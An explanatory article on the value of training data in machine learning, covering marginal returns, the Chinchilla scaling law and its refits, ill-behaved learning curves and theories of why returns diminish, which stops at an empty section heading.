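# The value of training data in machine learning: diminishing returns and influence functions

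## What it means for training data to have value

Machine learning produces computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. A spam filter, for example, can be made from thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The value of training data is the difference it makes to the finished program. This can mean how much the program improves overall when its makers add more examples, or how one example affected one output. The two senses need different mathematics, and an example can matter a great deal in one sense and hardly at all in the other.

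### Models, loss and training

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* uses a model with two parameters to predict a car's fuel economy from its weight. The version that best fits the lesson's data predicts miles per gallon as 35.94 minus 5.44 times the weight in thousands of pounds, or about 19.6 for a 3,000-pound car. Each training example in the lesson is one car, with its weight and true fuel economy. For other models, a training example can be a labelled image or a stretch of text.

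Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the true values. A common way to calculate it is to square each error and average the results. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example of five predictions with errors of 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The squares add up to 16, for an average of 3.2, and the single error of 3 accounts for 9 of the 16. Because squaring gives large errors more weight, one unusual example can dominate the loss.

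Training a model means finding parameters that give a low loss on the training examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the loss, finds the small change to each parameter that would reduce it fastest, makes that change, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with a single parameter θ, which always predicts θ. Suppose the training examples have the values 4, 6 and 11, and θ starts at 0. Under squared loss, an example with value x contributes a push of 2(x − θ), so the first three pushes are 8, 12 and 22, which average 14. Each step moves θ by the average push times a multiplier called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.25, θ moves to 3.5, then to 5.25, then to 6.125, and it settles at 7, the average of the three values. The example with value 11 supplied more than half of the first step. Because training adds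 up contributions in this way, a model's behaviour can in principle be traced back to its data.

The models behind chatbots and image generators are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units. Most of their parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between units, and a large model has billions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the first long stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples. The car model's loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent will reach if the steps are small enough, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest point of a neural network's loss.

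Language models train on text split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. N usually stands for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and n for the number of training examples.

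Developers usually split the training data into batches and adjust the model's parameters after each batch, rather than computing each step of gradient descent from the whole dataset. One pass through the training set is called an epoch. In Google's illustration, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 adjustments per epoch.

When people say that data improves a model, they usually mean that it lowers the test loss, the model's average error on data it did not train on. Developers keep some data out of training to measure this, because a model can reach a low loss on its training examples by fitting them so closely that it fails on new ones, which is called overfitting.

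### Aggregate value and individual value

The aggregate question is how far the test loss would fall if a developer with n training examples added more from the same source. The learning curve, a plot of test loss against the amount of training data, shows this. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) defines the curve exactly. For a given training method, its height at n is the expected error on new data after training on n randomly drawn examples, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn and over any randomness in the training itself. Because of this averaging, the height depends on the source of the data, the training method and n, but not on which examples were drawn. The same thousand images may therefore be worth a lot to one method and little to another.

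The marginal return on data is the fall in test loss from adding a small amount of data at a given dataset size. It usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and researchers often describe the decline with a power law. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish the learning curve, which plots error against dataset size, from a similar-looking plot of error against the number of passes over a fixed dataset. Extra passes get more out of the existing examples, while new examples add information.

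The individual question is which training examples are responsible for a particular thing a model did, such as labelling a photograph of a husky as a wolf. Methods that score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour are called training data attribution, and the prediction or text under investigation is called the query. According to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), anyone attempting attribution has to decide which behaviour to explain, which pieces of data to score, and how to measure an effect. The pieces can be as small as one token or as large as a whole collection of text, though most researchers score single examples. A score is positive if the example supports the behaviour and negative if it works against it.

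Researchers disagree about how to measure the effect. The leave-one-out effect is the difference in the model when it is retrained without the example. The Shapley value averages the example's contribution over every order in which the examples could have been added. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model, without retraining.

A training example can have almost no effect on a model's average performance but a large effect on its answer to a particular question. Suppose only one page in a training set of a billion web pages gives the opening hours of a village museum. Removing that page would leave the average test loss the same to many decimal places, but it might change the model's answer to a question about the museum.

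People want these numbers for practical reasons. Labels and measurements cost money, and Mohr and van Rijn list deciding how many more to acquire among the main uses of learning curves. Cleaning data depends mostly on the value of individual examples. Developers already filter out harmful text and duplicates before training, and scores for single examples could show them what else to drop or keep. Deng and colleagues describe using such scores to explain a model's behaviour, such as tracing a stated fact to its source or finding out why a model makes things up. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), a paper on computing such scores quickly, points out that training data typically comes from several providers of varying quality, and proposes valuation as a way to give each provider the reward it deserves. A score used to set payment has to be fair as well as accurate.

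### The simplest case: an average of n measurements

The one-parameter model from earlier is enough to show diminishing returns exactly. The goal is to estimate a quantity μ, such as the true weight of an object, from noisy readings. The readings are independent, and their errors have mean zero and variance σ². Training on n readings with squared loss gives their average as the estimate of μ.

The error of the average is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. Squaring the sum produces n squared errors, each with expected value σ², and a larger number of products of two different errors. The products have expected value zero, because the errors are independent and centred on zero. That leaves nσ² divided by n²:

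expected squared error = σ²/n

One more reading brings this down to σ²/(n + 1), so the marginal return is

σ²/n − σ²/(n + 1) = σ²/(n(n + 1))

With σ² = 100, which means that a single reading is typically off by about 10, the numbers run as follows.

| Readings so far (n) | Expected squared error | Removed by one more reading | Removed by doubling the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
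| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The eleventh reading removes about 9,100 times as much error as the 1,001st, but it is no better a reading. Both come from the same instrument with the same scatter, and shuffling the readings would not change the table. The marginal return diminishes even though the data contains no duplicates, its quality does not decline, and the model is not too small to absorb it.

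The decline comes from two factors in the formula, both of which shrink as n grows. The expected squared error before the new reading is σ²/n, and the new reading removes a fraction 1/(n + 1) of it. At n = 10, the reading removes 1/11 of an expected squared error of 10, while at n = 1,000 it removes 1/1,001 of an expected squared error of 0.1.

Squared error somewhat overstates the benefit of more data, because people usually care about the error itself. The typical error is the square root of σ²/n, so halving it takes four times as many readings, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The statistician Stephen Stigler says, "If you double your data, you don't double your information," in *New book outlines ‘the intellectual terrain of statistics’*, a University of Chicago News article about his book *The Seven Pillars of Statistical Wisdom*. Stigler adds that it is sometimes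 better to throw data away, and gives an example from the logician John Venn. A general needs ammunition for a fort. One spy reports that its guns take 8-inch cannonballs and another reports 9-inch. The average, 8.5 inches, is wrong if either spy is right. The σ²/n rule measures the squared error of an estimate, but for the general an estimate with a small error is as useless as one with a large error.

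In the same model, the effect of a particular reading depends on the readings already collected. Adding a reading x to n readings with average m moves the average by (x − m)/(n + 1). Suppose the true value is 50 and the first ten readings average 53, for a squared error of 9. An eleventh reading of exactly 50 moves the average to 52.73 and lowers the squared error to 7.4. A reading of 31, which is 19 too low, moves it to 51 and lowers the squared error to 1. A reading of 75 moves it to 55 and raises the squared error to 25. The most accurate of these three readings is therefore not the most useful. The figure of 0.91 in the table is an average over every possible eleventh reading and every possible set of ten before it.

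There is also a limit to how far additional readings can improve prediction. If the task is to predict the instrument's next reading rather than μ, the scatter of that reading adds to the error of the average, and the expected squared error becomes σ² + σ²/n. With σ² = 100, that is 110 after ten readings and 100.1 after a thousand. More data reduces only the σ²/n term. The remaining 100 is the irreducible loss, written E, which is the part of the test loss that no amount of data or model size removes.

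Whether the next reading is worth buying depends on its price. Mohr and van Rijn call a curve that sets a model's performance against its costs a utility curve, and data collection should stop at the point on it where more data would cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose a reading costs €1 and each unit of expected squared error in the estimate of μ costs €100. A reading then pays for itself if it removes more than 0.01 units of error. The hundredth reading removes 0.0101 and the next one 0.0099, so the buyer should stop at 100. If readings were a hundred times cheaper, the buyer should stop at 1,000, only ten times as many.

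## How test loss falls as data is added

A short calculation gives the whole learning curve for an average of readings, but researchers have to measure the curve for a large neural network. They train many models on different amounts of data and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) group scaling laws with the simple empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

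### The formula and the marginal return

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla law, after a language model that the team trained to test its conclusions. It gives the test loss L of a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

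The five constants E, A, B, α and β are positive, and researchers estimate them from training runs.

E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is not fully predictable. After "she opened the", for example, many words are plausible, and no amount of training can reveal which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it would remain even with unlimited data. B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

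Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a single pass through the data, so a larger D means both more text and more parameter updates. The data term therefore includes the loss from both too little information and too little training. The formula does not cover repeated passes over the same tokens.

Only the data term depends on D. Its derivative with respect to D is −βB/D^(β+1), so the marginal return per extra token is

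marginal return = βB/D^(β+1)

This is β times the data term, divided by D. A 1% increase in the data therefore removes about β% of the data term. The average of n readings is the special case β = 1 and B = σ². The formula then gives σ²/n², almost the same as the exact σ²/(n(n + 1)).

The marginal return shrinks as D grows for every positive β. At β = 0.3, each doubling of the data divides the marginal return by 2^1.3, or about 2.5. N does not appear in the formula for the marginal return, so an extra token should help a small model exactly as much as a large one.

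In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured how the marginal return to data varies with dataset size D and model size N, without assuming the Chinchilla law. They estimated the slope of the loss around each of about 400 training runs from neighbouring runs. The marginal return fell roughly as 1/D^1.3, which matches a β of 0.3. It also rose roughly as N^0.07, so a model ten times larger gained about 17% more from the same extra token. The Chinchilla law gets the rate of decline about right but omits the dependence on model size.

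### The size of the data exponent

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first broad measurement of how error falls as training data is added. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data, each roughly twice the size of the last. In all four fields the error fell as a power law. Most earlier theory gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

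Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.066 for models that predict the next word. This exponent is not comparable with β, because they fitted a power law to the whole loss rather than only the part above E. When the loss is levelling off towards a floor, fitting a formula without a floor gives a smaller exponent.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues combined model size N and data D in one formula, L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D, which also has no constant term E. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, in this case by about 3.2 times.

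Hoffmann's team attributed part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, the multiplier on each training step. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model reaches its best loss only if this schedule ends when the training data runs out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so losses measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been with a schedule fitted to that amount of data. This made training on less data look worse than it is.

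Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.285. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original results, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the Hoffmann paper, reading model size and computing power from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five runs that had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses. The remaining 240 gave a β of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

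Most of the gap came from a mistake in the original fitting. The 2022 program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop searching before it reached the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake. It also explains the 2022 paper's narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The 2022 constants also implied that the best use of computing power was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other methods gave about 20, which matched the Chinchilla model itself. The new constants agree with the lower figure.

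The table works out what the two sets of constants imply.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Data exponent β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cut in the data term from doubling the data | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 11.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Fall in loss from 300 to 400 billion tokens | 0.0174 | 0.0132 |
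| Fall in loss from 1.4 to 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.0028 | 0.0019 |

The last two rows show the effect of adding 100 billion tokens to datasets of two different sizes. With the 2024 constants, going from 300 billion to 400 billion tokens lowers the data term from 0.1321 to 0.1189, a fall of 0.0132. Adding 100 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, lowers the term from 0.0752 to 0.0733, about a seventh as much.

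The 2024 exponent is larger, but the gains in both of these rows are smaller under the 2024 constants because a larger exponent makes the data term approach zero sooner. The two sets of constants give the same marginal return at about 12 billion tokens. Beyond that point, an extra token lowers loss by less under the 2024 constants. Unlimited data would lower Chinchilla's loss by a further 0.142 under the 2022 constants, but by only 0.075 under the 2024 ones.

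Later work on the same runs has mostly supported the higher exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions. Refitting with corrected counts left β and E essentially unchanged. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) replaced the model-size term with separate terms for network width and depth, and obtained a β of 0.34.

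New runs give a wider range of values for β. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports 0.298 from 117 models trained on program code. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to two sets of runs and found 0.24 for one and 0.31 for the other. When they used only the runs from the second set that used less compute, its β rose to 0.36. Halving the data term takes 18 times as much data when β is 0.24, and about 7 times as much when it is 0.36. The exponent depends on the text, the model design and the choice of runs, so a developer cannot safely reuse one from another project.

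### Fitting the curve and extending it

To fit the law, researchers look for the five constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that each error counted relative to the size of the loss. They scored the errors with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so that a few unusual runs cannot dominate the fit. Because no formula gives the best constants directly, a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step. This search can stop at constants that are not the best, so Hoffmann and colleagues repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

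A good fit to existing runs does not guarantee a good forecast. One reason is that E and β can compensate for each other. Take two curves for a model of fixed size, where x is the amount of data in units of 10 billion tokens:

- 1.8 + 1/x^0.4
- 1.7 + 1.1/x^0.344

Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, the two curves differ by at most 0.01 in loss, which is about as precisely as Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the figure. But the first curve reaches a loss of 1.87 at 7.7 trillion tokens, while the second reaches it at only 2.3 trillion. A developer could hardly determine which budget to plan for from runs on up to 100 billion tokens.

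Real runs show the same problem. Videau and colleagues proposed a formula that raises the sum of the model-size and data terms to a power k before adding E, which lets the value of data depend on model size. On one set of runs, fitting the Chinchilla law gave an E of 1.75 and fitting the new formula gave 1.14. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so researchers could not distinguish a constant floor from a term that was still falling slowly. *Scaling Laws for Code* reports an E of 0.22 from the Chinchilla law and zero from a rival formula that fits the same runs slightly better. An estimate of E is therefore weak evidence about how far language models can improve.

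Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla law to four published sets of runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in each set, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread came from searches that had stopped short of the best fit, but better searching does not always remove it. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

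The choice of runs matters as much as the search. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and their effects on the loss are hard to separate. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two experimental designs using the same Wikipedia text gave values for A of 4.26 million and 239. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces forecasting errors to poorly chosen runs in another popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses of different-sized models at each computing budget. Badly tuned runs also distort the fitted curve. If the learning rate suits small models better than large ones, the large models' losses come out too high, and returns seem to diminish faster than they would with good tuning.

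The formula may also have the wrong shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law fits the Chinchilla runs relatively poorly, and that separate curves in D for each model size fit much better. Videau and colleagues held back their three largest runs and predicted them from the rest. The Chinchilla law missed by 5.2% on average and their own formula by 0.7%. Both had fitted the smaller runs closely, so the practical test of any such curve is how well it predicts the largest runs when they are held back. On the original Chinchilla runs the two formulas did about equally well, so the advantage of the new one depends on the data.

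### Learning curves with other shapes

Under the Chinchilla law, loss always falls as D grows, and each extra token lowers it by less, but not every learning curve follows this pattern. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) quotes statements from textbooks and papers that more data should help, then collects cases where it hurts. Many of the known cases were artificial problems like those Tom Viering and Marco Loog describe in their 2022 review of learning-curve shapes.

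*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. The paper calls a curve well-behaved if the error never rises with more data and each addition helps less than the one before. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, 14.3% of the curves clearly broke at least one of these rules.

Some test loss curves rise to a peak and then fall again as data is added, a pattern called peaking or sample-wise double descent. This can happen, for example, in a model with 100 parameters that predicts a number from 100 independent, normally distributed measurements. Suppose the squares of the true weights add up to 10 and the noise in each label has variance 1. Training finds the weights with the smallest squared error, and if several sets fit equally well, it takes the one with the smallest weights. Standard formulas give the expected squared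 error beyond the unavoidable noise.

| Training examples (n) | Expected extra error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 50 examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and choosing the smallest helps avoid extreme predictions. With 100, only one set fits exactly. It has to reproduce the noise in every label, which usually takes very large weights whose effects cancel out on the training examples but not on new ones. Beyond 100, the model can no longer fit all the noise, and the errors begin to average out. A developer who went from 50 examples to 90 would see the model get worse and might wrongly conclude that the new data was bad.

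Yan and colleagues found this peak in linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for sorting items into classes, when the number of examples was close to the number of measurements per item. Across all methods, 4.4% of curves peaked. That figure is less certain than the total of 14.3%, because their statistical test could produce up to 5% false alarms.

Other curves improve at first, then worsen and never recover, which is called dipping. The nearest-centroid classifier can produce such a curve. It averages the examples of each class and assigns a new item to the class with the closer average. Suppose half of all items belong to class B and always have the value 3. Class A items have the value 0 in 80% of cases and 20 in the rest. With no data, guessing is wrong half the time. With one example of each class, the A example is usually a 0, and the expected error rate is 16%. With a lot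 of data, the average of class A settles at 4, so the classifier assigns every 0 to class B, because 0 is closer to 3 than to 4. The error rate rises to 40% and stays there.

Dipping accounted for 7.1% of the curves, though Yan and colleagues caution that some might recover with more data than the datasets contain. A few methods produced most of the ill-behaved curves. Single decision trees produced them in 1.5% of cases, while one type of support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, did so in 58.1%. Rescaling the measurements to a common range, a routine precaution, rarely helped, although one form of it largely fixed the problem for simple neural networks.

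A further 5.9% of the curves were flat. This can happen because a dataset is so easy that a method learns all it can from the first 16 examples, or because there is too little data to learn anything. When Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, the models did little better than guessing until they had about 25 images of each kind. A curve can also go flat because the model is too small. In the same team's speech experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. This is consistent with the Chinchilla law, in which unlimited data lowers the loss only to E + A/N^α. The cause matters because more data is useless in the first case, essential in the second, and useful in the third only with a larger model.

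Yan and colleagues also found sudden drops in error at certain training set sizes, mostly in simple neural networks. They knew of no earlier examples on real datasets and did not estimate how common the drops are. A smooth formula fitted to the points before such a drop would not predict it.

The 14.3% figure does not apply to language models, because the database covers small tables, mostly classical methods, and default settings. Yan and colleagues measured each curve at four times as many dataset sizes as an earlier version of the database did, and found almost twice as many badly behaved curves. Studies of large models measure far fewer sizes, so they could miss a narrow peak between two sizes.

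### Loss and usefulness

People rarely care about test loss itself; they want correct answers or finished tasks, which can improve at a different rate. In the image experiments of Hestness and colleagues, doubling the data cut the loss by about 22%. The share of images for which the model's first guess was wrong fell by 19%, and the share for which all of its first five guesses were wrong fell by 29%. The models and data were the same, so how fast returns diminished depended on the measure used.

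A small change in loss can accompany a large change in test scores. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but less than a quarter of the training data. Training each model took about the same computing power. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of web text was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but it answered 67.5% of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU correctly, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. This comparison does not isolate the effect of data, since the models also differed in size and in some details of training.

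Data can even bring increasing returns for a while on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. For simplicity, let the error rate per step be 8% divided by the amount of data.

| Units of data | Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 19.9% |

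Each unit of data removes fewer errors than the last, but through the fifth unit, each adds more completed tasks than the last. After that, these gains shrink too. The effect is weaker when errors fall more slowly. If the error rate fell with an exponent of 0.366, the gains from equal additions of data would grow only until the model completed about 2% of tasks. The gains from successive doublings would grow until it completed about 37%, but each doubling needs twice as much new data as the last.

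The average loss can also barely change when a model gets much better at a rare but valuable skill. For example, one token in 10,000 might test a skill such as giving the right dose of an uncommon drug. If new data raises the model's probability for the right token from 5% to nearly 100%, the loss on those tokens falls by 3, but the average loss falls by only 0.0003. That is less than a sixth of the small gain that the 2024 constants predict for going from 1.4 to 1.5 trillion tokens.

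Loss can also fall without any change in accuracy. If a spam filter's confidence in its correct answers rises from 60% to 90%, its loss on those emails falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the filter still puts them in the same folders. To decide whether more data is worth its price, a developer therefore needs a learning curve for performance on the task as well as one for the loss.

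## Why returns diminish at the rate they do

The data exponent β is 1 for an average of readings, but most of the fits to language models gave values between 0.24 and 0.37. Ten times as much data removes 90% of the data term when β = 1, but only 54% when β = 1/3. Researchers disagree about why the exponent is smaller for language models, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of deep learning theory. In some theories the exponent comes from the statistics of the data, and in others it comes from the way neural networks train, which would make it much the same for any text.

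### What classical statistics predicts

Classical statistics predicts fast learning when a model has a fixed number of parameters and some setting of them is correct. The estimate of each parameter then behaves much like an average, and its typical error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of that error, so the excess loss falls as 1/n, an exponent of 1. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that this holds for virtually any model with more data than parameters. If the loss counts the absolute error instead of its square, the exponent is 1/2. Neither exponent matches the measurements, and Hutter concludes that an explanation requires data too complex for any finite model to capture completely.

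Error falls more slowly as examples are added when the model has to learn an unknown function of many inputs. Suppose the labels contain no noise and the model copies the label of the nearest training example. If n examples are spread over a cube with d dimensions, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as 1/n^(1/d), and the error shrinks with it as long as the function changes gradually. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples in one dimension and 2^10, or 1,024, times as many in ten.

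Under squared loss, this argument gives β = 2/d, so a β of 1/3 would require six-dimensional data. Images and texts have far more than six inputs, but the inputs are related, so the data may occupy a lower-dimensional space. Some researchers therefore measure the dimension of the data as the trained network represents it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious dimension of this kind.

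### Rare patterns come late

Hutter's own explanation uses a model that only memorises. Every example shows one pattern, such as a word, together with its label. The model answers correctly if it has seen the pattern before and fails if it has not. If pattern k has frequency θ_k, the expected error after n examples is

error = Σ θ_k (1 − θ_k)^n

This is the sum, over all patterns k, of the chance that the next item shows pattern k times the chance that none of the n examples showed it.

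The result depends on how common the rare patterns are. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. A convenient example gives the kth most common pattern a frequency of θ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), so the frequencies are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and sum to 1. As a rule of thumb, a pattern counts as learned once its expected number of appearances reaches one. Learning the first K patterns then takes K(K + 1) examples, and the remaining error is the combined frequency of all the rarer patterns, 1/(K + 1).

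| Patterns learned (K) | Examples needed | Error by the rule of thumb | Error by Hutter's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 420 | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 10,100 | 0.99% | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.10% | 0.089% |

Returns diminish because new examples mostly repeat old patterns. After 10,100 examples, the model learns nothing from more than 99% of new ones. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, so the exponent β is 1/2. More generally, if pattern frequencies fall as 1/k^(1+s), then β = s/(1 + s), and a β of 1/3 requires s = 0.5.

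Other frequency distributions give other curves. With a fixed number of equally common patterns, the error falls exponentially, and with frequencies that fall exponentially, it falls roughly as 1/n. Hutter tried the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book and got a reasonable but imperfect power law, which broke down at large n because the sample contains a finite number of different words. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but maintains that it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

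*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to neural networks, replacing memorised patterns with "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. It assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed follow a power law. If a network needs a certain number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, β is again s/(1 + s). The exponent is the same for a single pass through the data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

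They tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, in each of which the network had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The kth most common subtask had a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4, so the predicted exponent was 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, and the networks' average loss followed it. The loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly at different dataset sizes, and averaging over these drops produced the smooth curve. But as language models grew, their loss on most tokens of real text improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on many quanta, but the derivation of β assumes that each token depends on at most one.

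The theory also sets the exponent for model size equal to s, which ties it to β. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits the Chinchilla runs and finds an exponent of 0.35 for model size. That implies a β of 0.26, but the fitted β is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares three authors with the quanta paper, acknowledges that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

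A related family of theories attributes diminishing returns to weak features instead of rare patterns. In very wide networks, under some settings, training hardly changes the internal features, and the network behaves like a linear model that learns to use strong features before weak ones. If feature strengths follow a power law, the loss does too. But Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks are often far from these conditions and learn new features as they train.

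### Correlations over longer distances

Patterns in language are also harder to learn than a list of words, because a model has to infer them from how tokens occur together. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) assumes that a model learns a rule of an artificial grammar when the training data is large enough to reveal the correlations the rule produces. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied this idea to real text and obtained a value for β.

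The argument is that a model can use text from further back as its training data grows. With little data, it can learn that "of" often precedes "the". It needs far more to learn how a word depends on another one thirty tokens earlier, because that dependence is weaker and harder to tell from chance.

1. Let H(h) be the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the last h tokens. More context helps, but less and less, and H(h) approaches its final value with a gap proportional to 1/h^γ.
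2. For every pair of tokens, take the frequency with which one follows the other exactly h places later, and subtract the frequency expected by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting table measures its strongest pattern, and it falls as 1/h^κ. (The paper writes β for κ.)
3. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D. The correlation at distance h stands out from them only if 1/h^κ is larger than about 1/√D, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2κ)).
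4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss is close to H(h) at that distance. Putting the third step into the first gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2κ)).

The predicted data exponent is therefore

β = γ/(2κ)

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, κ is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Doubling the usable distance takes 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much data and removes 20% of the reducible loss.

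Cagnetta and colleagues found κ by counting tokens. They could not find γ that way because almost every long passage occurs only once, so they trained language models and recorded the loss at each context length. For short contexts, this loss levelled off as the dataset grew and was consistent across model designs, which suggests that it reflects a property of the text rather than of the model. The prediction therefore depends partly on training, but none of its inputs was adjusted to fit the learning curve.

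The team then trained models from scratch on datasets of different sizes and compared the slope of the loss with the prediction. The second corpus, WikiText, consists of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the value of context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| κ, from the decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
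| Measured on the 5 smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on the 8 smallest | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured on the 12 smallest | 0.149 to 0.175 | no data |

The measured ranges are 95% intervals. The agreement is good for a formula with no adjustable parameters, although on TinyStories the measured exponent falls as larger datasets are included. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model can read.

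The paper also tests a more detailed prediction, that the learning curves for different context lengths should all have the same shape once the loss is multiplied by h^γ and the data divided by h^(2κ). For most models, the rescaled curves coincided. With a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, they matched best when κ was between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range. A κ of 0.65 would make the predicted exponent 0.25, and the paper does not explain why that model's overall learning curve was still compatible with 0.185.

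In these small experiments, the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The central estimate of γ for WikiText comes from three points, and the decay of WikiText's correlations changes slope at about 32 tokens, so the exponent could well differ on larger datasets. Step 4 also depends on the model. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, that a GPT-2-style model learns quickly enough within the usable distance, but they expect shallow networks and simple counting models to fail this condition and learn more slowly.

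### The one-third hypothesis

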